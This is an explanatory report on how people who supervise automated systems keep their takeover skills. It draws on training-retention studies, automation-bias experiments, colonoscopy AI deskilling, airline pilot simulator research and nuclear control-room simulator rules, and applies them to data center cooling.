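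The Bochum students forgot much faster than these figures would suggest. After two hours of training, they could probably only just perform the task, and small mistakes had a large effect on gas output. Supervisors who train for longer should lose their skills more slowly. At the average rate in the meta-analysis, though, people would lose more than half of their gain in accuracy after a year without using the skill, which matters for deciding how often a data center should repeat its training.

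Ansquer, Mesnier and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, studied still longer gaps. They asked 107 emergency doctors in France and French Guiana to treat a mannequin representing an unconscious three-month-old infant. Of these, 88 had taken the same simulation course in pediatric emergencies at different times over the previous five years, and 19 had never taken it. Doctors who mostly treat adults rarely see such cases, much as supervisors rarely see chiller lockouts.

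| Time since the course | Median score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 85 |
| 6 months to 2 years | 70 |
| 2 to 4 years | 70 |
| 4 years or more | 35 |
| Never trained | 35 |

The course had no measurable effect on performance four years later. Years of clinical experience made no difference to the scores. Some steps were common in every group, including the untrained one. More than 70% of the doctors ventilated the infant with a bag and mask and checked the pulse, which emergency doctors also do for adults. More than half of the most recently trained doctors inserted a tube into the stomach, a step the course had taught, but under a third of the next group did. By analogy, supervisors are likely to keep the skills they use on normal shifts, such as reading trends or changing a setpoint, and lose the steps used only in emergencies.

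The doctors' confidence did not reflect their skill. Those who had trained four or more years earlier rated their confidence 6 out of 10, while those trained within the previous six months rated theirs 5. A company that waits for its staff to ask for refresher training may wait too long.

Ansquer and colleagues tested different doctors at each interval instead of following the same ones for years, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Results stayed flat between six months and four years and then dropped suddenly, which looks more like a difference between groups than a forgetting curve. The participants were also volunteers. The study is stronger evidence that the benefit of one course eventually disappears than of when it disappears.

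### Practice with automation that fails

All of these people knew that they had to act, but a supervisor watching autonomous control first has to realize that something is wrong. The main danger at this stage is complacency, which means checking an automatic system too little because it is usually right. Complacency leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the system.

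In a 2008 laboratory experiment, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more of the relevant plant data before accepting a recommendation. This training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, and people who followed wrong advice tended to have checked little of the data.

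*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion experiment, also with 24 people. During training, some participants experienced the aid failing to detect faults, while the others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced missed faults relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors.

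The two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. If so, the silent run of the Sydney exercise, in which the BMS shows frozen readings and no alarm, would teach a supervisor to compare the BMS with the EPMS. It might not make the same supervisor more willing to question an AI system that confidently identifies the wrong pump as faulty. An instructor would have to stage that failure separately. Telling trainees about a possible failure is also a poor substitute for letting it surprise them.

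Two experiments with 24 people each are limited evidence, and a broader review was less encouraging. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, arises when people have several tasks at once, and cannot be overcome by simple practice. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automatic aid even when it is wrong. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because simple practice with a reliable system gives people more reason to trust it, whereas the Berlin experiments made the system fail. The companion experiment and the review both found that training did not help with commission errors.

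The evidence from data centers on this point is only anecdotal. Managers told Uptime Institute about staff who concentrated so hard on scanning QR codes during their rounds that they walked past visible fuel and coolant leaks. The staff had let a digital checklist determine what they looked at, though no AI was involved.

### Endoscopists who worked without their AI

The best-known evidence that AI can make people worse at noticing things comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers.

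At the end of 2021, four colonoscopy centers in Poland introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A trial then randomly assigned the days on which the software was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each center after the change. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

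Before the software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterward, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The rate fell at all four centers. On days with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was somewhat better than without the software but no better than before they had it.

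The trial randomized the days after the software arrived, but the main comparison is between two periods, and no center went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

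The centers that started with the highest rates also had the largest drops, one of them from 39.7% to 27.6%. Chance tends to produce that pattern, because an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, names seasonal variation as another possible cause and reports no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

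*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter in *Endoscopy*, describes contrary evidence from Japan. Okumura and colleagues found that detection rates kept improving over three years even when doctors worked without polyp-detection software, especially among the best performers. The letter focuses on the finding that, in the same data, doctors using the software found fewer large adenomas and less than half as many invasive cancers, perhaps because it drew their attention to trivial growths.

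If the drop in the Polish study was real, disuse is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still worked without the software in 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period. A change in how they visually searched the colon is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping them, and that habit could persist when the AI is off.

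In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that clinicians redirect their attention when a tool reliably does part of the job, and that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or misleading. They proposed measuring performance with and without AI separately, along with the usual remedy of scheduling periods of work or simulation with it switched off. But the Polish doctors already had the software off for nearly half their examinations, and their detection rate still fell. Periods without AI may keep people able to do the work without keeping them as watchful as before. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials can establish whether the effect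 is real.

### How much of a takeover this covers

The evidence is strongest for *acting*, the step in which a supervisor carries out a known sequence. People who repeat a sequence a week or so after learning it make fewer mistakes the next time they need it, including under stress. In a data center, such sequences would include restarting pumps and chillers or shedding load in a planned order. The 2022 review found that physical resemblance to the real equipment had little influence on how well people retained complex skills. Trainees' understanding of how the task worked in practice mattered more. A simulator with plain screens and a realistic plant model might therefore be enough to refresh a sequence.

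Practice helps people notice the kinds of failure they have met in training. How long that alertness lasts on quiet night shifts is untested. The colonoscopy result, if it holds up, suggests that regular work without AI may not be enough to maintain alertness.

There is hardly any evidence that practice preserves skill at *diagnosing*. The refresher experiments in Bochum gave students a procedure to carry out and no fault to find. Even in the experiment with a new fault, the experimenters told the students what had gone wrong before they began. A supervisor who sees thirteen stopped chillers and has to work out that the pumps never received a run signal faces a harder problem than any of these students did. *Choosing a mode* is closer to the task in which students had to pick between two sets of steps. Practice reduced mistakes in that task, but output still fell by almost three-quarters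 in two weeks.

None of these experiments tested whether practice preserves the ability to stabilize a plant that responds slowly. The student start-ups lasted three or four minutes, while a water loop may take an hour to show the effect of a correction. The finding that continuous skills last longer is encouraging, but it comes from other tasks. Participants also never had to hand control back to software or remember to remove an override before doing so.

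According to the review, teams lose some of their ability to coordinate and share information during a long break, on top of what each member forgets. The review found no studies of refreshers for teams doing complex work, and the study by Vogel and colleagues, with 45 participants, is an early attempt to fill that gap. In one promising experiment on initial training, instructors deliberately disrupted teams' routines so that members could not settle into a fixed pattern, and these teams performed best after a break. A data center could do the same on a simulator by cutting the radio link to the roof halfway through a restart.

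## What flight simulators have and have not preserved in pilots

For most of a flight, airline pilots watch software run the machine and take over if the software stops, much as data center supervisors do. The law requires pilots to practice these takeovers in simulators, and researchers have tested what working pilots can still do without automation.

### Who qualifies the simulator and who checks the pilot

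A full flight simulator is a copy of one aircraft type's cockpit, with a view out of the windows and a platform that moves, driven by a computer model of how that aircraft flies. In the US, Part 60 of the aviation regulations, *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, sets the standards (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, text in force in July 2026). Every simulator must have a sponsor, such as an airline or a training center, that is responsible for its condition. The sponsor gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data from the manufacturer's test flights, and the simulator has to match them in tests the FAA witnesses. A pilot qualified on the real aircraft also flies every listed task. A manager then signs a statement that the simulator handles like the aircraft within its "normal operating envelope," the range of speeds,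 altitudes and angles used in ordinary flight.

The sponsor repeats the measured tests every year and, within the 24 hours before any use, checks that the simulator works. Instructors log each defect. The sponsor has 30 days to repair a broken part, and nobody may use the simulator for a task that needs that part until it is fixed. If the aircraft's manufacturer revises its data, the sponsor has to tell the FAA. A simulator automatically loses its qualification if the sponsor moves it to another location, however close. These rules guard against the kind of drift that makes data center twins inaccurate.

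eCFR's *Training Program* requires airlines to provide training facilities, instructors and enough check pilots, who test other pilots. The FAA approves the program provisionally and gives final approval only after seeing how it works. Normally, a pilot who passes the flight check early can skip the remaining training hours. If pilots at one training base fail a fifth of these early checks within six months, the base loses that option until its training improves.

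Captains must complete recurrent flight training, or pass a check instead, at least every six months, according to a May 2025 copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. Other pilots do so once a year. The simulator course that can replace a check includes at least four hours at the controls. In one version, a complete crew flies two legs of a realistic trip and handles faults that could occur on it.

### What an hour in a simulator is worth

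Researchers measure how much flying a simulator can replace with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

(control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) / simulator hours

The control group trains only in the aircraft, the other group starts in the simulator, and both train until they reach the same standard. A ratio of 0.5 means each simulator hour saved half an hour of flying.

The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases, because the first hours teach what the simulator teaches best. Suppose students need 50 hours in the aircraft without a simulator:

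| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours still needed | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Aircraft hours saved per added simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 37 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 32 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If a simulator hour costs 30% as much as an aircraft hour, the first 20 simulator hours cost as much as six hours of flying and save 13. The next 20 cost the same but save only five, so the school should stop at around 20 hours, even though 40 hours would still save money overall. The US Defense Department was paying for studies of this trade-off in the 1970s, including Orlansky's *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training* (1977).

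The ratio of aircraft hours saved to simulator hours varies widely in real training. Ortiz (1994) found a ratio of 0.48 for students learning basic maneuvers. Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer (2000) replaced 7.8 hours of beginners' aircraft training with nine hours in a fairly simple simulator. The students still reached the standard without falling behind, which implies a ratio of about 0.87.

The broadest early review was a 1992 meta-analysis from the US Navy's training systems center, by Robert Hays and colleagues. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*, it started with 247 articles and reports, but only 26 experiments had enough information to analyze, and 19 of those were about jets. More than 90% of the jet comparisons favored training in a simulator and an aircraft over training in the aircraft alone.

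Transfer ratios are good evidence that simulators help people learn to fly. They are weaker evidence that simulators help experienced pilots stay ready for emergencies, because they measure how soon a student reaches a standard, not how much a professional retains years later. Nobody can calculate a ratio for a high-altitude stall in an airliner, because that would require training a control group by stalling real airliners, which no airline would do.

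### Whether the simulator has to move

Of all the parts of a full flight simulator, the moving platform would be the least useful to a data center trainer, and research suggests that pilots may not need it much either. *The Effect of Simulator Platform Motion on Pilot Training Transfer* (Vaden, 2002) pooled earlier experiments on platform motion. A 2005 study with the same title found a slight advantage for motion that could have been due to chance, according to AVweb's *Simulator Training*. AVweb also describes a larger 2012 meta-analysis, which found no evidence that training with motion made pilots fly better in real aircraft.

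Studies that find no benefit from simulator motion don't rule one out, because few experiments can measure transfer to a real airliner. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator* (2018), for example, compared a full flight simulator with a cheaper device that has a moving seat, but measured pilots' control inputs and precision in a simulator rather than an airliner. Motion may also matter for a few skills. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, one pilot estimated that ground trainers convincingly recreate illusions of the body's sense of balance only 10 to 15% of the time.

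Military research has found that how instructors teach with a simulator matters more than how closely it resembles the aircraft. Skills transferred poorly from even elaborate simulators when every student followed the same fixed schedule, but transferred well from simpler ones when students practiced until they met a standard.

### What airline pilots could still do without automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

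In part of the test, the pilots flew by hand along a route stored in the flight computer. On some runs they had the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and on others they had only the basic instruments. Using only the basic instruments on arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments, missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven, and missed the altitude by more than 300 feet on five. With the autopilot on, there were four speed errors and one altitude error, and the differences could have been due to chance.

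The pilots did worse in the fast climb that follows an abandoned landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they steered by the flight director and two of 32 when they used only the basic instruments, so following the computer's cues was not easier than flying without them.

Navigating without the flight computer was much harder. The pilots had to use radio beacons, which they had all learned to use in early training but no longer practiced. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. But four did not set the final course to the runway, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

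The researchers then secretly switched off the system that warns of failed instruments and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Followed the bad reading into an error | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

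Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but noticing often did not prevent the error. All five pilots who did not compare altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off four or more times before they sorted out the problem, and one set it off 13 times.

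The drifting sensor in the data center example and the lagging altimeter both require someone to distrust a reading and compare it with another. Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the practice may cover only a few familiar failures. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether simulator sessions preserve the ability to diagnose faults, and it is discouraging, although a comparison this small would have detected only a large benefit.

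About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation does. Weak skills could also cause the mind-wandering, since pilots who find navigation difficult may be more inclined to leave it to the computer and think about something else.

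The study didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Hand skills also depend on practice more than the results from these 16 pilots suggest. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing. They found that the pilots' manual flying depended on how much recent practice and training they had.

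Manual skills that fade seem to come back quickly. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 beginners to hold a simulated aircraft steady and retested them after two to six months without practice. Their skill declined quickly at first and then more slowly, and they relearned it faster than they had originally learned it.

### The event that training left out

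On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with airspeed readings they could not trust. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

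The faulty readings lasted only about a minute. Holding the aircraft's existing attitude and engine power would have kept it flying, but the crew never recognized the stall. The stall warning made diagnosis harder because it stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept, and it sounded again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

The crew had attended the airline's simulator program, but the French investigators found that neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed, or for flying by hand, at high altitude. Simulators of the time were also poorly suited to teaching a full stall, because manufacturers had mostly supplied data from within the normal flight envelope.

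The US changed its rules after this crash and one near Buffalo in February 2009, in which the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop pulled back on the controls in response to a stall warning. The Buffalo crash killed fifty people, and Congress ordered better stall training the next year. The FAA's 2013 rule, section 121.423, requires extended envelope training. Every two years, according to eCFR, airline pilots must practice slow flight by hand, recovery from unusual attitudes, and flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed, the situation the Air France crew faced. They must also recover from a full stall with an instructor's guidance. The FAA proposed matching simulator standards in its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014) and adopted new ones in 2016. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply with the training rule, almost ten years after the Air France crash.

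The stall training has a sound basis, but there is little direct evidence that it works, because airliner stalls are too rare for accident numbers to show an effect quickly. For data centers, it matters more that aviation added this exercise only after people had died, even though it already had detailed accident records, government investigators and qualified simulators. The missing pump signal in Sydney was likewise discovered only through an outage.

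### Predictable and unpredictable practice

Section 121.423 does not require the stall to be a surprise. Steve Casner and two airline pilots had already tested 18 working 747 pilots on emergencies the pilots had practiced. The pilots responded well when an emergency arrived as it did in training, and noticeably worse when the same emergency came unexpectedly.

Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch institute TNO, saw a similar problem when pilots faced an unexpected stall. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle," and that it was not yet clear how to train for surprise.

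In Landman's next experiment, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each practiced for about half an hour, flying 14 runs in which an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers told ten of the pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and had them repeat nearly identical runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For them, the type of failure changed every two runs, and its timing, the side affected and the wind also varied. After each new failure, the researchers explained to them what it had been.

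The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice. In the test, pilots flew a circuit around an unfamiliar airport while one engine slowly lost power and the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of ten in the predictable group, where four pilots lost control. When the aircraft slowed to its critical speed, the predictable group was using 56% throttle on average and the varied group was using 19%. High power on one engine makes the aircraft harder to control at that speed, and varied practice seems to have taught this principle better than repetition did.

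The advantage did not carry over to a different kind of fault. Between practice and the main test, the researchers gave both groups an unexpected fault unrelated to engines or rudders, in which the displayed airspeed slowly drifted below the true value. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A data center instructor could expect practice with varied chiller faults to prepare staff for a new chiller fault, but not necessarily for an inaccurate temperature sensor.

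The experiment tested pilots soon after practice, so it does not show how long the advantage lasts. The researchers also moved three pilots, two of them instructors, into the predictable group to balance experience. That group did worse, even though the move should, if anything, have helped it.

Studies published in 2026 show that preparing pilots for unexpected events is still an unsolved problem. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* distinguishes surprise, which comes from rare or puzzling events, from startle, which comes from sudden, loud or threatening ones. The study included extra surprising scenarios because its designers expected that it would be hard to surprise enough pilots, who know that things go wrong in simulators. *Unraveling the Unexpected* investigates which events pilots find most unexpected and how training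 for them could improve.

### Hand-flying in normal service

Pilots must train in simulators, but regulators mostly just advise flying by hand on ordinary flights. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when traffic, weather and workload allow. In its 2022 guidance on managing the flight path, it repeats that advice and asks airlines to write policies for hand flying, but sets no minimum number of hours. The UK regulator, the CAA, has also worried about pilots losing practice at flying by hand, and its *Pilot training review* (2017) examined British pilot training at a time of increasing automation.

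How pilots fly by hand matters as much as how often they do it. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also turned off the flight director. Casner and colleagues think that following the flight director's commands probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. They also recommend more frequent practice at navigating and diagnosing, either in flight or on ordinary computer simulators, which they consider well suited to practicing these skills. The data center equivalent of following the flight director would be a shift in which the supervisor enters every setpoint by hand but copies the values from the software.

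### Practice that comes with the job

Pilots fly so much that their record doesn't show what simulators would achieve alone. At eight simulator hours a year, the pilots in the 747 study would have flown roughly 78 hours for each hour in the simulator. They also took off and usually landed by hand, and had trained on manually flown aircraft before they used a flight computer. No airline has kept a comparison group that flies without recurrent simulator training, so researchers can't separate the simulator's effect from the job's.

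Few of the pilots in the 747 study still practiced flying on the basic instruments alone, and none practiced navigating by radio beacon. Their scanning and steering held up reasonably well, but their navigation did not, even though they spent hundreds of hours a year in a cockpit. Keeping track of a system and working out what comes next therefore seem to need their own practice. A cooling supervisor relies mostly on these skills when taking over, but under autonomous control may go a year without choosing a chiller sequence or reconciling two conflicting sensor readings.

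## How nuclear plants train control room crews on simulators

Nuclear control room operators have a job closer to a data center cooling supervisor's than pilots do, because they get almost no practice with failures on an ordinary shift, while pilots fly by hand at least briefly on most trips. The operators mostly watch a reactor run at steady power for 18 to 24 months between refuelings, and automatic systems shut it down if something goes badly wrong. The US has required simulator tests for them since 1987, largely because of an accident that their training had not covered.

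### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours.

President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators therefore believed the valve was shut. The leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, so the water level in that tank rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. Part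 of the fuel melted, although *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade association, NEI, reports no injuries or deaths.

The crew had plenty of time but misdiagnosed the problem. A supervisor who had just arrived at the plant suspected the relief valve and had a backup valve shut, which stopped the leak.

The plant's operating company had bought part of its training from Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor system and owned a simulator. According to the commission's overview, the simulator's console differed significantly from the real one, and the instructors did not know the exact procedures in force at the plant. Before the accident, nobody had programmed the simulator to show the pressurizer level rising as the pressure fell, as it did for the operators, so trainees could not have learned there that the two readings can move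 in opposite directions.

Operators also trained for only one failure at a time, because license applications analyzed accidents that way. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes, while the relief valve was stuck open.

The sticking relief valve was a known fault, unlike the missing pump signal in Sydney. The President's Commission found that such valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and that the company neither told its customers nor stressed the fault in its own courses. Thirteen months before the accident, one of the company's senior engineers had warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on the warning. Someone first had to pass the incident reports to the instructors, so better simulation software would not have fixed this.

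### From one shared simulator to one per plant

The commission recommended that every utility have ready access to a control room simulator and that operators train on it regularly. Few plants had their own at the time. In 1982 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules for simulator training and testing, and the NRC did so in 1987. According to the Federal Register (2001), the 1987 rule required every operating test to include a walk through the plant and a session on a simulator. License applicants also had to make five significant changes to the real reactor's power or reactivity.

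Operators usually take the test on a plant-referenced simulator. Federal rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, define this as a simulator that models the systems operators use in the control room, includes the operating consoles, and lets operators follow the real plant's procedures. Babcock & Wilcox's simulator would not have met the requirement for consoles, and probably not the one for procedures either. A utility must ask for the NRC's approval to test operators on anything else, such as a simulator of only part of the plant.

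In 2001 the NRC let applicants do part of their required practice on the simulator instead of the reactor. Vick and Goodman, in *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 "Simulation Facilities"*, attributed the change to better technology and more than 14 years of successful use. A 1999 NRC staff paper reported that utilities wanted the change because it would save money and let instructors give each trainee more time and a wider range of maneuvers. The utilities had a financial interest in that argument, but it is hard to see how a trainee could safely practice a large leak on a working reactor.

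### How engineers check the simulator

The NRC's rules call for performance testing, defined in the eCFR as comparing the simulator with the "actual or predicted" performance of the reference plant. Engineers have recordings of the plant's startups, power changes and shutdowns, so they can rerun those events on the simulator and compare the curves. They have no recording of a large pipe break there, so they compare the simulator with the predictions of detailed safety calculations, which researchers have checked against experiments in test facilities.

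The industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, defines how closely a simulator must match its plant. The 1985 edition, which plants used to meet the 1987 rule, had separate tests for steady operation and for faults. In steady operation, the simulator's most important readings had to be within 2% of the plant's, and the less important ones within 10%. During a fault, each reading had to move in the expected direction and obey the laws of physics. The simulator also had to trigger every alarm and automatic action that the plant would have, and no others.

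The data center twins described earlier, with typical errors of 1 to 3%, would do well on the steady test. Their developers have published nothing comparable to the alarm test, which matters more for a takeover because trainees respond to alarms and automatic actions. The standard's test for faults is fairly loose. A simulator could still pass if its water heated up twice as fast as it should, as long as every reading moved in the right direction and the alarms came in the right order.

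The NRC's early rules spread simulator tests over four years, with a quarter done each year. In 2001 the NRC dropped that schedule and moved toward testing the scenarios that instructors use. In an objection that the NRC published with its replies, one commenter argued that instructors already checked their scenarios and that the new testing could add to the utilities' work. The newer approach focuses testing on errors that trainees will notice, but it could miss an error in how the simulator reproduces a fault that no instructor has yet thought to use.

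Utilities must keep simulator test results for four years and promptly correct any mismatch with the plant or justify leaving it. Before the NRC examines operators, utilities must show it any test failures they have not yet fixed. For practice that counts toward a license, the simulator's reactor core model must match the plant's most recent fuel load. Refueling changes how the core responds, much as new racks change how a data hall responds, so engineers must update the simulator after each refueling.

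### Requalification and the training shift

Section 55.59 of the NRC's rules requires licensed operators to requalify continuously, through back-to-back training programs of up to two years each. Operators take a written exam in each program and an operating test every year. In the test, a crew handles faults on the simulator while examiners watch, and each operator also carries out individual tasks. The rule lists maneuvers that operators must practice, with about a dozen required every year, including a leak of reactor coolant, a loss of electrical power and a loss of feedwater. Plants may replace the list with a program based on their own analysis of the job, which the NRC calls a systems approach to training.

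To keep a license active, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the real control room every quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge again. These hours give operators the feel for the plant's current state that Bainbridge described, while the simulator lets them practice handling faults.

Plants need extra staff to cover for operators who are away training. A week has 168 hours, so four crews working 42 hours each are just enough to staff a control room around the clock. Many US plants employ a fifth or sixth crew so one crew at a time can leave the rotation and train together. The Singapore data center where Fong works has four team leads, which would be just enough to cover the week.

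The NRC sets no minimum number of simulator hours, but the crew rotation allows a rough estimate. With five crews, each could train for about ten weeks a year. If vacations and refueling work take half of those weeks, and the crew spends half of each remaining 40-hour week on the simulator, each operator would get about 100 simulator hours a year, more than 12 times the 747 pilots' eight hours. The extra crew is probably a larger continuing expense than the simulator's software. A running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift, so a fifth crew adds the salaries of at least four highly trained people.

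### How much trained crews differ

Simulators also let researchers watch what licensed crews do when something fails. The NRC needs this information because its risk assessments include estimates of how likely a crew is to miss a necessary action. Specialists make these estimates using human reliability analysis methods, and for years different methods gave different results.

Beginning in 2006, researchers tested human reliability analysis (HRA) methods against real crews on the full-scope research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes how they compared 14 analyses submitted by specialists with what the crews did. *International HRA Empirical Study*, by Bye, Lois and colleagues, covers the scenarios in which a tube breaks inside a steam generator. Radioactive water then leaks into the clean steam system, and the crew has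 to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it.

Fourteen crews faced two versions of this fault. In the simple version, radiation alarms pointed to the leak. In the harder one, a steam pipe broke just before the tube did. The plant automatically closed its steam lines, so the usual radiation alarms did not appear. The crews had to infer the leak from other signs, such as rising water in one steam generator.

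| Version | Time to isolate the leak, fastest to slowest crew | Study's time limit | Crews that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation alarms work | about 10 to 21 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Steam pipe break hides the alarms | about 20 to 45 minutes | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |

All the crews were licensed and used the same procedures, yet in both versions the slowest crew took about twice as long as the fastest. Removing one familiar clue roughly doubled every crew's time. The silent run of the Sydney exercise also removes a clue.

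In the harder version, the typical crew took about 25 minutes and the slowest took almost 80% longer. If data center teams vary as much, a site where a typical team needs five minutes should allow about nine. The 120 kW rack with a buffer tank has about six minutes, which is enough for the typical team but not for the slowest, and an operator who timed only one good team in a drill would miss this.

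The researchers also ran ten crews through a simulated loss of all water supply to the steam generators. The last resort is to cool the reactor directly by opening its relief valves and pumping in cold water, which has to start before the steam generators run dry. In the harder version, two of the gauges that tell a crew when to start read falsely high. Most crews began too late. They followed the procedure correctly but relied on false readings, as a data center supervisor would by trusting the drifting sensor on the chilled water supply.

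A few crews can show that people differ, but they can't measure a rare error. The study started from a neutral assumption known as Jeffreys' prior. If x of n crews fail, the average estimate of the failure probability is then

(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

This gives an estimated failure rate of 10% for one failure in 14 and 50% for seven. If all 14 crews had succeeded, the estimate would still be 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. A data center could run the Sydney exercise once with each of its four teams, see them all succeed, and still have an average estimate of 10%.

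The Halden crews were European and worked at computer screens instead of their home plant's panels, which may have slowed them. American specialists questioned whether the results applied to US crews, so *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) used a US plant's training simulator and a handful of crews. The scenarios were a total loss of feedwater followed by a broken tube, a loss of the water that cools the reactor pumps and their seals, and a broken tube alone. This time the specialists could visit the plant and interview its operators and trainers, and several teams applied each method.

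The broad findings agreed with those from Halden. Forester and colleagues found that teams using the same method could still make different predictions. The teams differed in their estimates of a scenario's difficulty and the time a crew would need, and in their impressions from interviews with trainers. The more useful lesson for a data center is that even experts who know a plant and its crews predict crew performance unreliably, so a timed exercise is a better guide than an estimate in a staffing plan.

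### Did simulators make the plants safer?

American power reactors have run much better since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and none has had a comparable accident. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one.

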